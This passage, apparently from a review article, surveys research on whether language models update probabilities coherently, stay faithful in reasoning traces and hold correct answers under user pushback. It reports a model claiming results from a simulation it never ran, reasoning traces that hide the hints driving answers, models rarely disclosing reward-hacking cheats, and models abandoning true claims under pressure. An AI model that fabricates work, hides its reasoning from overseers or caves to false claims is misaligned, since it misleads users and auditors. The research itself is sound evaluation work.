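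Some of the drift probably came from the odd format. Llama answered 78% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% in the repeated format without the starting answers. Adding the starting answers brought accuracy back to 78%.

Steadier probabilities were not always better calibrated. Adding the five starting answers cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.176 to 0.128 on a set of exam questions, but raised it from 0.127 to 0.197 on the commonsense questions. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the martingale property as necessary for Bayesian reasoning, not as evidence of calibration.

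### Updating when the right answer can be calculated

Martingale tests can show that something is wrong with a model's updates, but not what the updates should have been. Showing that requires a problem in which Bayes' rule gives a definite answer. Filbry and colleagues, whose betting tests appeared in the previous section, built two such problems.

The first test is a game of 20 Questions with 40 animals as possible targets. The model asks yes-or-no questions, keeps a list of candidate animals and rates how well each fits the answers so far. The researchers apply Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is for each animal, then compare the results with the probabilities the model gives. This tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with its own estimates, even if those estimates are wrong.

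The second, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins and experiments, so the model can't use anything it memorised in training. Each of five worlds has eight classes of protein and six experiments. The prompt contains the starting probabilities and all the information needed to calculate how likely each result is for each class. A formula gives the answer in the simple version, but the hard version has no formula and requires a simulation with many random draws.

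The researchers measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the correct probability of each hypothesis and q is the model's. If the correct posterior is 80% clot and 20% no clot, a model that gives 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.09. One that gives 99% and 1% has a divergence of 0.43, because it has almost ruled out a hypothesis that has a 20% chance of being true. Filbry and colleagues chose this version of the measure because it penalizes that mistake heavily, and a scientist who discards the true hypothesis too early may never return to it.

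They first ran five open models, including Gemma 4 and the older Qwen2.5, without a reasoning trace. In both games, all of them diverged substantially from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. The errors also led the models to choose poorly what to ask or measure next. By the end, the models' average probability for the true answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked out the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weakest did no better than guessing.

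Three of the models could also write a reasoning trace. When they did, their divergence on the simple version of ProteinWorld fell almost to zero, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the Bayesian program throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for up to ten questions.

Reasoning alone was not enough for the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation. It could not run one, so it either used a crude approximation or reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it was allowed to run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

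These results show that current models can apply Bayes' rule when given the inputs. A doctor's question rarely includes them, so the model usually has to estimate the likelihoods itself, such as how often a swollen calf occurs with and without a clot, before combining them.

That difference may explain an apparently opposite result. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to update on evidence, measuring each by its "information processing gap", or how far its updates deviate from Bayes' rule. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow learned rules of thumb, which often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

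Following Bayes' rule exactly can give a less accurate answer than departing from it if the model's likelihoods are wrong. Suppose a model estimates that the blood test is positive for 95% of patients with a clot and only 5% of those without. After a positive result, Bayes' rule would raise its probability of a clot from 60% to 97%, although the correct figure is 80%. A model that moved only half as far would reach 78%, which is much closer. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to the models' picture of the world. In ProteinWorld the prompt supplies the correct probabilities, so departing from Bayes' rule can hardly help.

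In the study where the tester supplies the likelihoods, a small gap therefore means that the posterior is right. In the other study, the model supplies them, so a small gap means only that the model's conclusions follow from its own assumptions.

### A secret that nobody wrote down

Updating also requires something that stays fixed while the evidence changes. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by reversing the roles in 20 Questions. The model secretly picked one of ten numbers or ten objects and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had picked, so the question could not affect the main game.

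In almost every game, the item changed at least once. The table gives the share of turns on which it changed.

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Objects | Objects, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | – | 23% | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

Random sampling explains little of this, because the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Reasoning had no consistent effect. The other player could not always detect the changes. GPT-4o never contradicted its earlier answers in any game, because each new item also fitted them.

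The model may never have made a lasting choice, which would explain the changes more simply than the drift in a hidden goal that Luo and colleagues describe. The model produces each reply from the text so far, and that text contains the instruction to pick an item but not the item. When someone asks what it picked, it generates an item that fits the conversation. The problem went away when the researchers put the chosen item in the text, which supports this explanation.

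The same thing could happen when a doctor asks a model what it had in mind in an earlier answer. The reply may fit everything in the conversation even if the model came up with it only after being asked.

### Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

A reasoning trace should be better evidence than a later explanation because the model writes it before the answer, but it can still describe work that never happened, as Gemini's imaginary simulation shows. Researchers call a trace faithful if it gives the considerations that led to the answer. They can't observe those considerations directly, so they usually change something in the prompt that affects the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.

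In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model prompts containing several solved multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions. Biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Those models wrote explanations only because the prompt asked for them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason. They planted six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in a file's metadata, and looked at questions where the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers adjusted these scores for random switching between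 runs.

Suppose a model's diagnosis in the woman's case changes from "a pulled muscle" to "a clot" when the file name contains the word "thrombosis". If the trace discusses only the swelling and the flight, a doctor who reads it will think the diagnosis was based on them. Each statement in the trace may be true, but the trace is misleading because it omits the file name, which changed the diagnosis.

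Planted hints are artificial, and models may not give misleading reasoning without them, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested ordinary comparisons in 2025. They asked whether one thing was larger, longer or later than another, then separately asked the question with the two things swapped. A model that answers "yes" both times must be wrong once, yet it may give a plausible argument each time. In some cases, the model changed the facts it cited to suit the answer. The researchers ran each question repeatedly and counted only large differences that fitted a wider pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

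GPT-4o mini produced contradictory pairs at a rate of 13% and Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7%, but the rate was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The last two models are also the ones that didn't mention most of the planted hints. These results are compatible, because a hint gives the model a shortcut that an ordinary comparison lacks. A low rate of contradictions therefore doesn't show that a model would disclose a shortcut if it had one.

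Later work has tried to assess the trace itself. Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHEVAL*, point out that voting over several runs counts only the final answers, not how the model reached them, so ten runs can agree even if each one reasoned badly. Their method represents each trace as a graph and measures how well its steps fit together. Less coherent traces were also less faithful in 88.9% of the configurations they tested. Coherence is an imperfect guide to faithfulness, though, because a justification written to fit a conclusion can be perfectly coherent, like the explanations in Turpin's experiment, which were dangerous because they read so well.

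### What an incomplete trace is good for

Some researchers reply that these tests ask too much, because a trace can be useful without listing every influence on the answer. In 2025, the evaluation group METR repeated the hint experiments with clues that took substantial work to use, and the models almost always showed that work in their traces. A Google DeepMind team made a similar argument the same year, distinguishing reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer from reasoning that it needs to find one. The team found that the second kind was much harder for models to hide.

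In ProteinWorld, the models could do the calculation only with a reasoning trace, so at least part of the calculation must have taken place in the text. An error in that text is likely to be the cause of a wrong posterior. By contrast, when a file name gives away the diagnosis, the model needs no calculation and can use the name without writing anything down.

Incomplete traces also help more when someone reads many of them. If a model mentions a hint 25% of the time, a doctor who reads one trace will probably miss it. An auditor who reads 20 traces affected by the same hint has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one mention, if the mentions are independent. Yanda Chen's team also trained models in settings where cheating earned a high reward, but in most of these settings the models mentioned the cheat less than 2% of the time. At 2%, the auditor would have only a 33% chance of seeing a mention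 in 20 traces.

A model's mention of a hint is strong evidence that it noticed the hint, but failing to mention it is only weak evidence that the model missed it. A tester can check more reliably whether the file name matters by changing it and running the case again.

### Do stated beliefs predict decisions?

The same approach works for stated probabilities. If a model's 30% is more than a response to being asked for a number, it should help predict the model's choices.

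*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss from a bad decision into the part that comes from having the wrong probability and the part that comes from choosing an action that doesn't fit the stated probability. If treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1 and failing to treat a clot has a loss of 4, treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of a clot is above 20%. At a true probability of 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 with treatment and 1.2 without it, so not treating adds 0.5. The table shows which part is responsible for this added loss.

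| Stated probability | Choice | Cost of the wrong belief | Cost of not acting on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | No treatment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | Treatment | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row the decision is better than the stated belief, which suggests that the model used a different probability when it made the choice. An accuracy score based on decisions alone would not reveal the problem.

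Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case and for a decision under stated costs. On tables with one feature or none, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort made no costly errors, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. With more features, the best models made errors, mainly because they got the probabilities wrong.

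Some of those probabilities were defensible. The correct answers depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't say so, and a model could reasonably have considered which features they were. When the researchers scored the answers on the assumption that this mattered too, the loss from wrong beliefs fell.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often made choices that didn't fit its own stated probabilities, even on the simplest tables. When given the probability and asked only for the decision, it made the matching choice in 87% to 90% of cases. With reasoning, it reliably made the matching choice. A user who turns off reasoning to save time may therefore get a reasonable probability with a recommendation that contradicts it.

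In ordinary use, nobody tells the model how bad each mistake would be, so a tester can't tell which action its stated belief implies. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that work without this information. The study used four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout each stated the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or make no diagnosis.

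The first test checks whether a model's stated probability leaves out anything the model has picked up about the illness. If it leaves nothing out, then among all the patients given a 30% probability, those the model diagnoses should be ill no more often than those it doesn't. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision cut the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% or 6% for the others, though for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning the average reduction could not be distinguished from zero.

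Yamin and colleagues infer that models have relevant information they do not report, but random variation could produce the same result. If a stated probability varies from run to run, it is a noisy reading of the case, and a decision made in another conversation is a second reading. Two readings together are more informative than one, as with noisy thermometers, even if the model withholds nothing. Averaging the stated probability over many runs before applying the test would reduce this effect.

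The second test checks whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and the results in six more were compatible with a weaker version of this rule. Only Llama 4 Scout, on the fever task, clearly broke it. So most models are more likely to diagnose when they state a higher risk, although passing both tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

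The researchers also ran a version of the martingale check on the same patients. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill, the probability given each possible value of some further fact about the patient, and how likely each value was. The weighted average of the later probabilities should equal the first one. The models' averages were off by considerably more than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here, so a model's stated probability can predict its current decisions fairly well but still be a poor guide to the probability it will give after the next test result.

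## What happens when someone pushes back?

A doctor telling a model that it is wrong is also evidence, though usually weaker than a blood test result. How much the model should revise its answer depends on how often that doctor is right.

### How much an objection is worth

Suppose the model is 90% sure the woman has a clot, and a colleague who is right about such cases 80% of the time says she doesn't. In 100 cases like this, 90 patients have a clot, and the colleague wrongly disagrees with the model on 18 of them. The other ten have no clot, and the colleague rightly disagrees on eight. The model is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69%, so it should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 69%.

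The calculation is shorter in odds. The model starts at 9 to 1 in favor of its answer. Disagreement from a colleague who is right four times as often as wrong divides those odds by four, leaving 9 to 4. Disagreement from someone who is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged.

| Who disagrees with a model that is 90% sure | Correct confidence afterwards | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone right half the time | 90% | Keep |
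| Someone right 80% of the time | 69% | Keep |
| The same person, repeating the objection | Still 69% | Keep |
| A second person right 80% of the time, who judged the case separately | 36% | Change |
| A lone specialist right 95% of the time | 32% | Change |

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model and the objector make mistakes independently. The model should change its answer only if the objector's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. For example, a model that was 70% confident in its answer should switch if the objector is right 80% of the time.

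A changed answer is not always a fault. In the first example, lowering the probability of a clot from 90% to about 69% is justified revision. A model that switched to "no clot" would have capitulated. One that stayed at 90% would have been stubborn, even though it was right to keep "clot" as its answer.

According to the first section, an objection without evidence should change nothing. That holds for a person who would object whether the answer was right or wrong, but real users may be more discerning. Suppose users object to 5% of a model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they object to 45 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so an answer that draws an objection is right only 47% of the time. Even a bare "I don't think that's right" would then be a good reason for doubt.

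The best defence of models that do badly on the tests below is that a user who objects may know something the model doesn't. The tester usually objects to every answer, or only to right ones, but the model can't know that. The defence is stronger for questions where users are likely to have information the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient may well have such information, but few users have private information about what causes global warming.

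### Answer, objection, second answer

In the basic test, a tester asks a model a question, objects to its reply and asks again, recording the model's answer and confidence both times. Some answers would change even if the tester asked again without objecting, so a careful tester also sends a neutral message, such as "please answer again", in a separate copy of the conversation and compares how often the answer changes in each case.

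Philippe Laban and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023, called the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models did classification tasks and then got a reply such as "Are you sure?" On average they changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17%. The same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. When the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Both studies tested models that are no longer in use, and the replies expressed doubt without giving a reason for it.

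In 2025, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London ran a test closer to the calculation above. A model chose between two answers, such as two latitudes for a city, and then received advice from another model, along with a statement of that model's accuracy. The researchers showed the model its first choice in some trials and hid it in others. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were more confident in a choice, and changed it less often, when they could see that they had made it. But they also gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice, so the same model can seem stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in another.

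If a model is 70% confident, an adviser who is right 80% of the time should raise that to 90% by agreeing and lower it to 37% by disagreeing. The drop is larger in percentage points (33 against 20), but both changes shift the odds by a factor of four. Only a larger factor for disagreement than for agreement would show that a model overreacts to criticism.

The two biases can also cancel out. Suppose a model should be 90% sure but states 99%, then drops to 69% when the colleague objects. The final figure is right, but the model divided its odds by 44 to reach it when it should have divided them by four. A tester who recorded only the second confidence would miss both errors.

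A fair test must challenge a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right, and changes 30% of its answers, right or wrong, when challenged. It gives up 24 right answers and corrects six wrong ones, so it ends with 62 right. A tester who challenged only the right answers would miss the six corrections. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) avoids this with a "stick-or-switch" test for medical questions, which scores a model's conviction against incorrect suggestions separately from its flexibility.

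Models can be stubborn. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models diagnosed crop diseases from pictures, read one another's reasoning and could then revise their diagnoses. Grok 4.20 revised its diagnosis in only 1.3% of cases, so a test that rewarded only firmness would have ranked it first, even though it was among the less accurate of the three. Qwen-VL still cited Grok's reasoning for 324 changes of diagnosis.

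### Fifteen models and the climate

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a large study of how reliably AI models answer questions about climate change. It covered up to 33 models and tested how 15 of them responded to pushback. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers disputed the models' correct answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by citing made-up evidence.

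All 15 models abandoned some of their answers. Das reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. The disputed answers were correct at first, so the models abandoned about a third of them. Some models even agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

In *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, Heath (2026) writes that every model abandoned correct answers after repeated prompting, but about two thirds of the answers survived all three stages. Of the answers they abandoned, the models gave up roughly eight in ten at the first disagreement. Plain disagreement therefore overturned about a quarter of all the correct answers, and claimed expertise and invented evidence overturned another 6% or 7%.

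Disagreement always came first, so it was tested on all the fragile answers, while the other two kinds of pressure were tested only on answers that had already survived disagreement. The figures therefore don't show that disagreement is more persuasive than invented evidence. Comparing the three would require testing each in separate, fresh conversations.

Most of these reversals look like capitulation by the standard set out above. A model should be at least 99% sure that carbon dioxide is the main driver of recent warming, and an objection from someone who is right 80% of the time should lower that only to 96%. A claim of expertise deserves more weight if it is true, but the model can't check it. Invented evidence is harder to handle because a fabricated study looks much like a real one to the model. The model could reasonably lower its confidence a little in response, but a single unknown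 study shouldn't outweigh decades of research.

The UNESCO study doesn't show which models to worry about, because it names only two of the 15 it tested and gives no separate results for any, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. An average loss of a third could come from 15 similar models, or from ten that gave up 45% of their answers and five that gave up 10%. Illingworth therefore tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about the climate. Only one chatbot gave ground, apparently ChatGPT, judging by the title. The test involved only 27 conversations, nine per chatbot, so it is anecdotal evidence about the products of late 2026 and can't rank them.

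### The same falsehood, over and over

A University of Arizona study, in which a user kept repeating a false statement such as "a square has five sides", found much lower rates. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the falsehood (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*).

The seven models, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5. University of Arizona News reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable to repetition and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. A model that is less sure of a fact should give more weight to someone who disputes it, but only the first time, because repeating the objection adds no new information.

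The researchers also found that some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the statement from one reply to the next, a pattern they called "reverberation". Nothing could justify this either, for the same reason. Marvin Slepian, the cardiologist who led the study, warned that someone relying on such a model for a critical decision might act or not act purely by chance.

Two of the other results are hard to interpret. DeepSeek R1 ranked as the easiest to persuade by argument, but mostly because it tended to reply with sarcasm, which the researchers could not score reliably. Four models, including GPT-4o, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. This is reassuring if they recognised the errors, but a model that reverses its answer whenever it is questioned would also score 100%, and the FlipFlop results suggest that this behaviour was once common.

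UNESCO's figure is about a third and Arizona's is at most 12.3%, partly because the two studies counted different things. UNESCO measured the share of right answers lost by the end of a conversation, and Arizona measured the share of single responses that affirmed a falsehood. If GPT-3.5 affirmed a falsehood in 12.3% of its responses, independently each time, 33% of three-response conversations would contain at least one affirmation. That happens to match the UNESCO loss, but the same calculation gives only 0.24% for the best Arizona model.

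The pressure differed too. Arizona's user repeated one claim, while UNESCO's escalated and backed the claim with false credentials and data. A model can also abandon a right answer without affirming a wrong one, for instance by saying that "scientists disagree", and one study might count such a reply when the other wouldn't. The topics differed as well, because a user can pretend to have overturned the evidence for climate science, but a square has four sides by definition. The models' age alone can't explain the gap, because the older models had the lower rates.

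### Pressure without an objection

A user can also mislead a model without contradicting it. A team led from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) built a test for this called HAUNT, described in RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*. A chatbot first writes true and false statements about a film or a book. In a separate conversation, it judges which are true. The tester then works one of the false statements into a chat, as in "For me, I really love the scene where …", and checks whether the chatbot accepts it.

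The test needs no answer key because it compares each chatbot's verdict after a nudge with its earlier one. All five chatbots tested were susceptible to some degree, and Stuff (2026) reports that models may accept, when nudged, claims they had already identified as false. These claims included scenes with dinosaurs and time machines. Some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

Mentioning a wrong belief in the question also does damage. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested questions with and without additions such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The additions raised error rates in ordinary models and in versions trained to sound warmer. The warmer versions made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when the user stated a wrong belief. But they also made 6.8 points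 more when the user stated none, so only about four points of the difference are extra deference to the user. In this respect the manner of a model, and not only its knowledge, affects how easily it gives way. (Irrelevant praise and criticism can also shift stated confidence, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed.)

### Thirty right answers out of thirty

A model that gives the same answer every time may still abandon it when shown misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Measuring confidence by agreement between samples would give 100% for each question. When the researchers added misleading context to the prompts, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International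 Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after reading that other agents agreed on him.

Those 995 questions were a pilot. For the main experiments, Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 questions about science, the arts, society and sport, each with a plausible wrong answer. They put two kinds of pressure on four open models with 30 or 32 billion parameters.

| Source of the pressure | Conflicting version | Merely distracting version |
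|---|---|---|
| Other agents | They give the wrong answer | They discuss true facts about the wrong answer |
| Documents, from a friend's remark to an academic paper | Facts about the right answer, with the wrong name substituted | True facts about the wrong answer |

If the right answer is Newton, the distracting version might consist of true statements about Leibniz. These statements aren't evidence about the question, so a model that changes its answer because of them has failed.

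The conflicting version is less clear-cut. Two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time should overturn an answer held with 90% confidence. Giving the same answer thirty times doesn't prove that a model should be more than 90% confident, since it could repeat a mistake every time. A model that yields to a unanimous panel may therefore be reasoning well. This argument is weaker if the panel consists of models trained on similar text, because they may all make the same mistake. Documents raise the same difficulty, because companies often connect models to a search engine so that recent documents will override what the models learned in training. A model that ignored every document contradicting its training would be useless for that purpose.

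With a single misleading item in the prompt, accuracy fell much less than in the pilot, mostly by between 10% and 30%. It fell further as the number of agents grew. When every agent gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3-30B was right 62% of the time on its more fragile answers and 81% on its firmer ones. A single agent giving the right answer helped a lot, as a lone dissenter did in the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s. So the 33.8% shows how bad the collapse can be, not the normal effect of one misleading sentence.

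### Judging an answer by its neighbours

Xu and colleagues distinguished the fragile answers from the firm ones before applying any pressure. Their idea is that a model can memorise one isolated fact, but is unlikely to get the surrounding facts right as well unless it knows the subject. They wrote about eight related questions for each original one, sampled ten answers to each, and combined the results:

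Score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of right answers to the original question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related ones. Suppose a model always names Viana and answers four questions about his career correctly in 100%, 90%, 80% and 30% of samples. The product of these four shares is 0.216 and its fourth root is 0.68, so the score is also 0.68. An ordinary average would give 0.75. A single low share lowers the score more than it would lower an average, and the score is zero if the model never gets one of the related questions right.

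The researchers called this Neighbor-Consistency Belief and compared the top and bottom 35% of answers. They used only questions each model had answered correctly in every sample. The table shows the percentage fall in accuracy under pressure.

| Model | Agents, high score | Agents, low score | Documents, high score | Documents, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
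| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

The low scorers lost more accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Agreement between samples couldn't have revealed this difference, because every answer in the table had perfect agreement. Still, the score is only a modest guide to whether any one answer will stay right. When Qwen3-30B faced other agents, about 82% of replies in the high group and 71% in the low group stayed right. Predicting from the group alone would give an AUROC of about 0.58.

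The gap in accuracy between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers is larger for some models than for others. Under pressure from agents, Qwen3-30B was 49.0% accurate on the lowest-scoring 5% of its answers and 87.7% accurate on the highest-scoring 5%, while the reasoning version was 83.0% and 86.9% accurate. Each of these groups has about 30 questions. The gap between high- and low-scoring answers did not steadily grow or shrink with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

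Accuracy here excludes replies in which the model declined to answer. The reasoning version declined more often on low-scoring questions, so its apparent firmness on them partly reflects caution. For a user, "I'm not sure" is much better than the wrong name, but it still leaves the question unanswered.

Thinking step by step before answering did not reliably protect models against pressure. When agents applied the pressure, it increased the fall on Qwen2.5's low-scoring answers from 25.7% to 31.6%. When documents did, it increased the fall on Qwen3-30B's high-scoring answers from 14.6% to 33.9%. Asking the model in a second turn to reconsider its reply worked better, reducing the fall on Qwen3-30B's low-scoring answers under pressure by agents from 28.8% to 16.0%.

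The choice of questions favours that second turn, however. The models knew all the answers beforehand, so a model that had just been misled could usually get back to the right answer by changing its mind. The experiment doesn't show what reconsidering would do when the model's memory is wrong and the document is right. (Xu and colleagues also used related facts to train a model, which the next section covers.)

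### Which beliefs survive the others?

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) describes a newer measure, based on how a belief fits with everything else a model accepts. The paper's example is a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The two true beliefs look equally strong when considered alone, but the one about Oslo has a plausible rival.

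The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who held that a belief is stable if it stays probable enough whichever other statement we assume, so long as the believer doesn't reject that statement. Under this definition, one exception counts as much as a thousand. The graded version counts them:

Stability of P = (number of statements x for which P(P given x) is above t) / (number of statements x)

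Here x is any other statement that the model either believes or takes no side on, and t is the threshold for belief. If the model's confidence in a belief stays above t for 176 of 200 such statements, the belief's stability is 0.88.

The researchers got these probabilities from probes rather than by asking the models. They trained the probes on the models' internal activations to classify statements as true, false or neither, and applied a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". They set t to the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classed as beliefs. This ties the threshold to the model, but one weakly held belief can lower it for all the rest. With three classes, t can be as low as one third.

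The study covered 12 models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Beliefs about the locations of cities had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probability a model assigned to a statement accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject. The rest was probably not all noise in the probes, because the same statements tended to be unusually fragile across different models. The correlations between pairs of models were positive 99% of the time but modest, at around 0.2 to 0.3. Some of that agreement may come from the wording of the statements, since all the models were tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe.

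In a further test, the researchers challenged the models repeatedly in conversation and compared beliefs that a model held with equal probability but different stability. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). If stability made no difference, we would expect about 18. The 36 results aren't independent, and the count doesn't show how much further the less stable beliefs moved.

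A tester can compute Xu and colleagues' score by asking the model ordinary questions, but needs the right answers to all the related ones. Graded stability requires labelled statements for training the probes and access to the model's internals, but it can then score a belief whose truth nobody has checked. It will give a high score to a false belief that fits well with the model's other beliefs. If stability predicts resistance, the model will keep asserting that belief when a user correctly disputes it.

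## Can models be trained to be stable?

Ordinary post-training tends to make models overconfident because it rewards right answers regardless of the confidence stated with them. The most direct remedy is for the reward to score the stated confidence as well.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q after each answer and rewarded it with

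Reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. With 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the first term is worth p on average. The Brier penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as the section on scoring showed, so the expected reward is

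p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model's expected reward is highest when its reported confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct. That reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer with the highest p. If the woman with the swollen calf has a 70% chance of a clot and a 30% chance of a pulled muscle, answering "a clot" with 70% confidence has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.09 for answering "a pulled muscle" with 30% confidence.

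The reward needs both terms. Under the Brier penalty alone, "a clot" at 70% would lose 0.21 on average, while an absurd answer such as "a broken arm" at 0% would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that training for calibration alone can teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers in this way. The penalty also needs an upper limit. If the Brier term were replaced with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the absurd answer would earn a higher average reward whenever the best real answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

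The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer without enough information. The table compares results on HotpotQA with averages over six question sets not used in training.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
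|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row shows the score for a model that gives 100% confidence to every answer. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it roughly halved the base model's error, but an ECE of 0.21 is still large. Discrimination transferred much better. On a new subject, the model's confidence still ranked its answers about as well, even though the confidence values were wrong.

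The separate classifier requires a second large model, but it did nearly as well on HotpotQA. When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, the classifier matched the new reward's ECE on maths (0.10) and had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. The new reward did better mainly on unfamiliar subjects.

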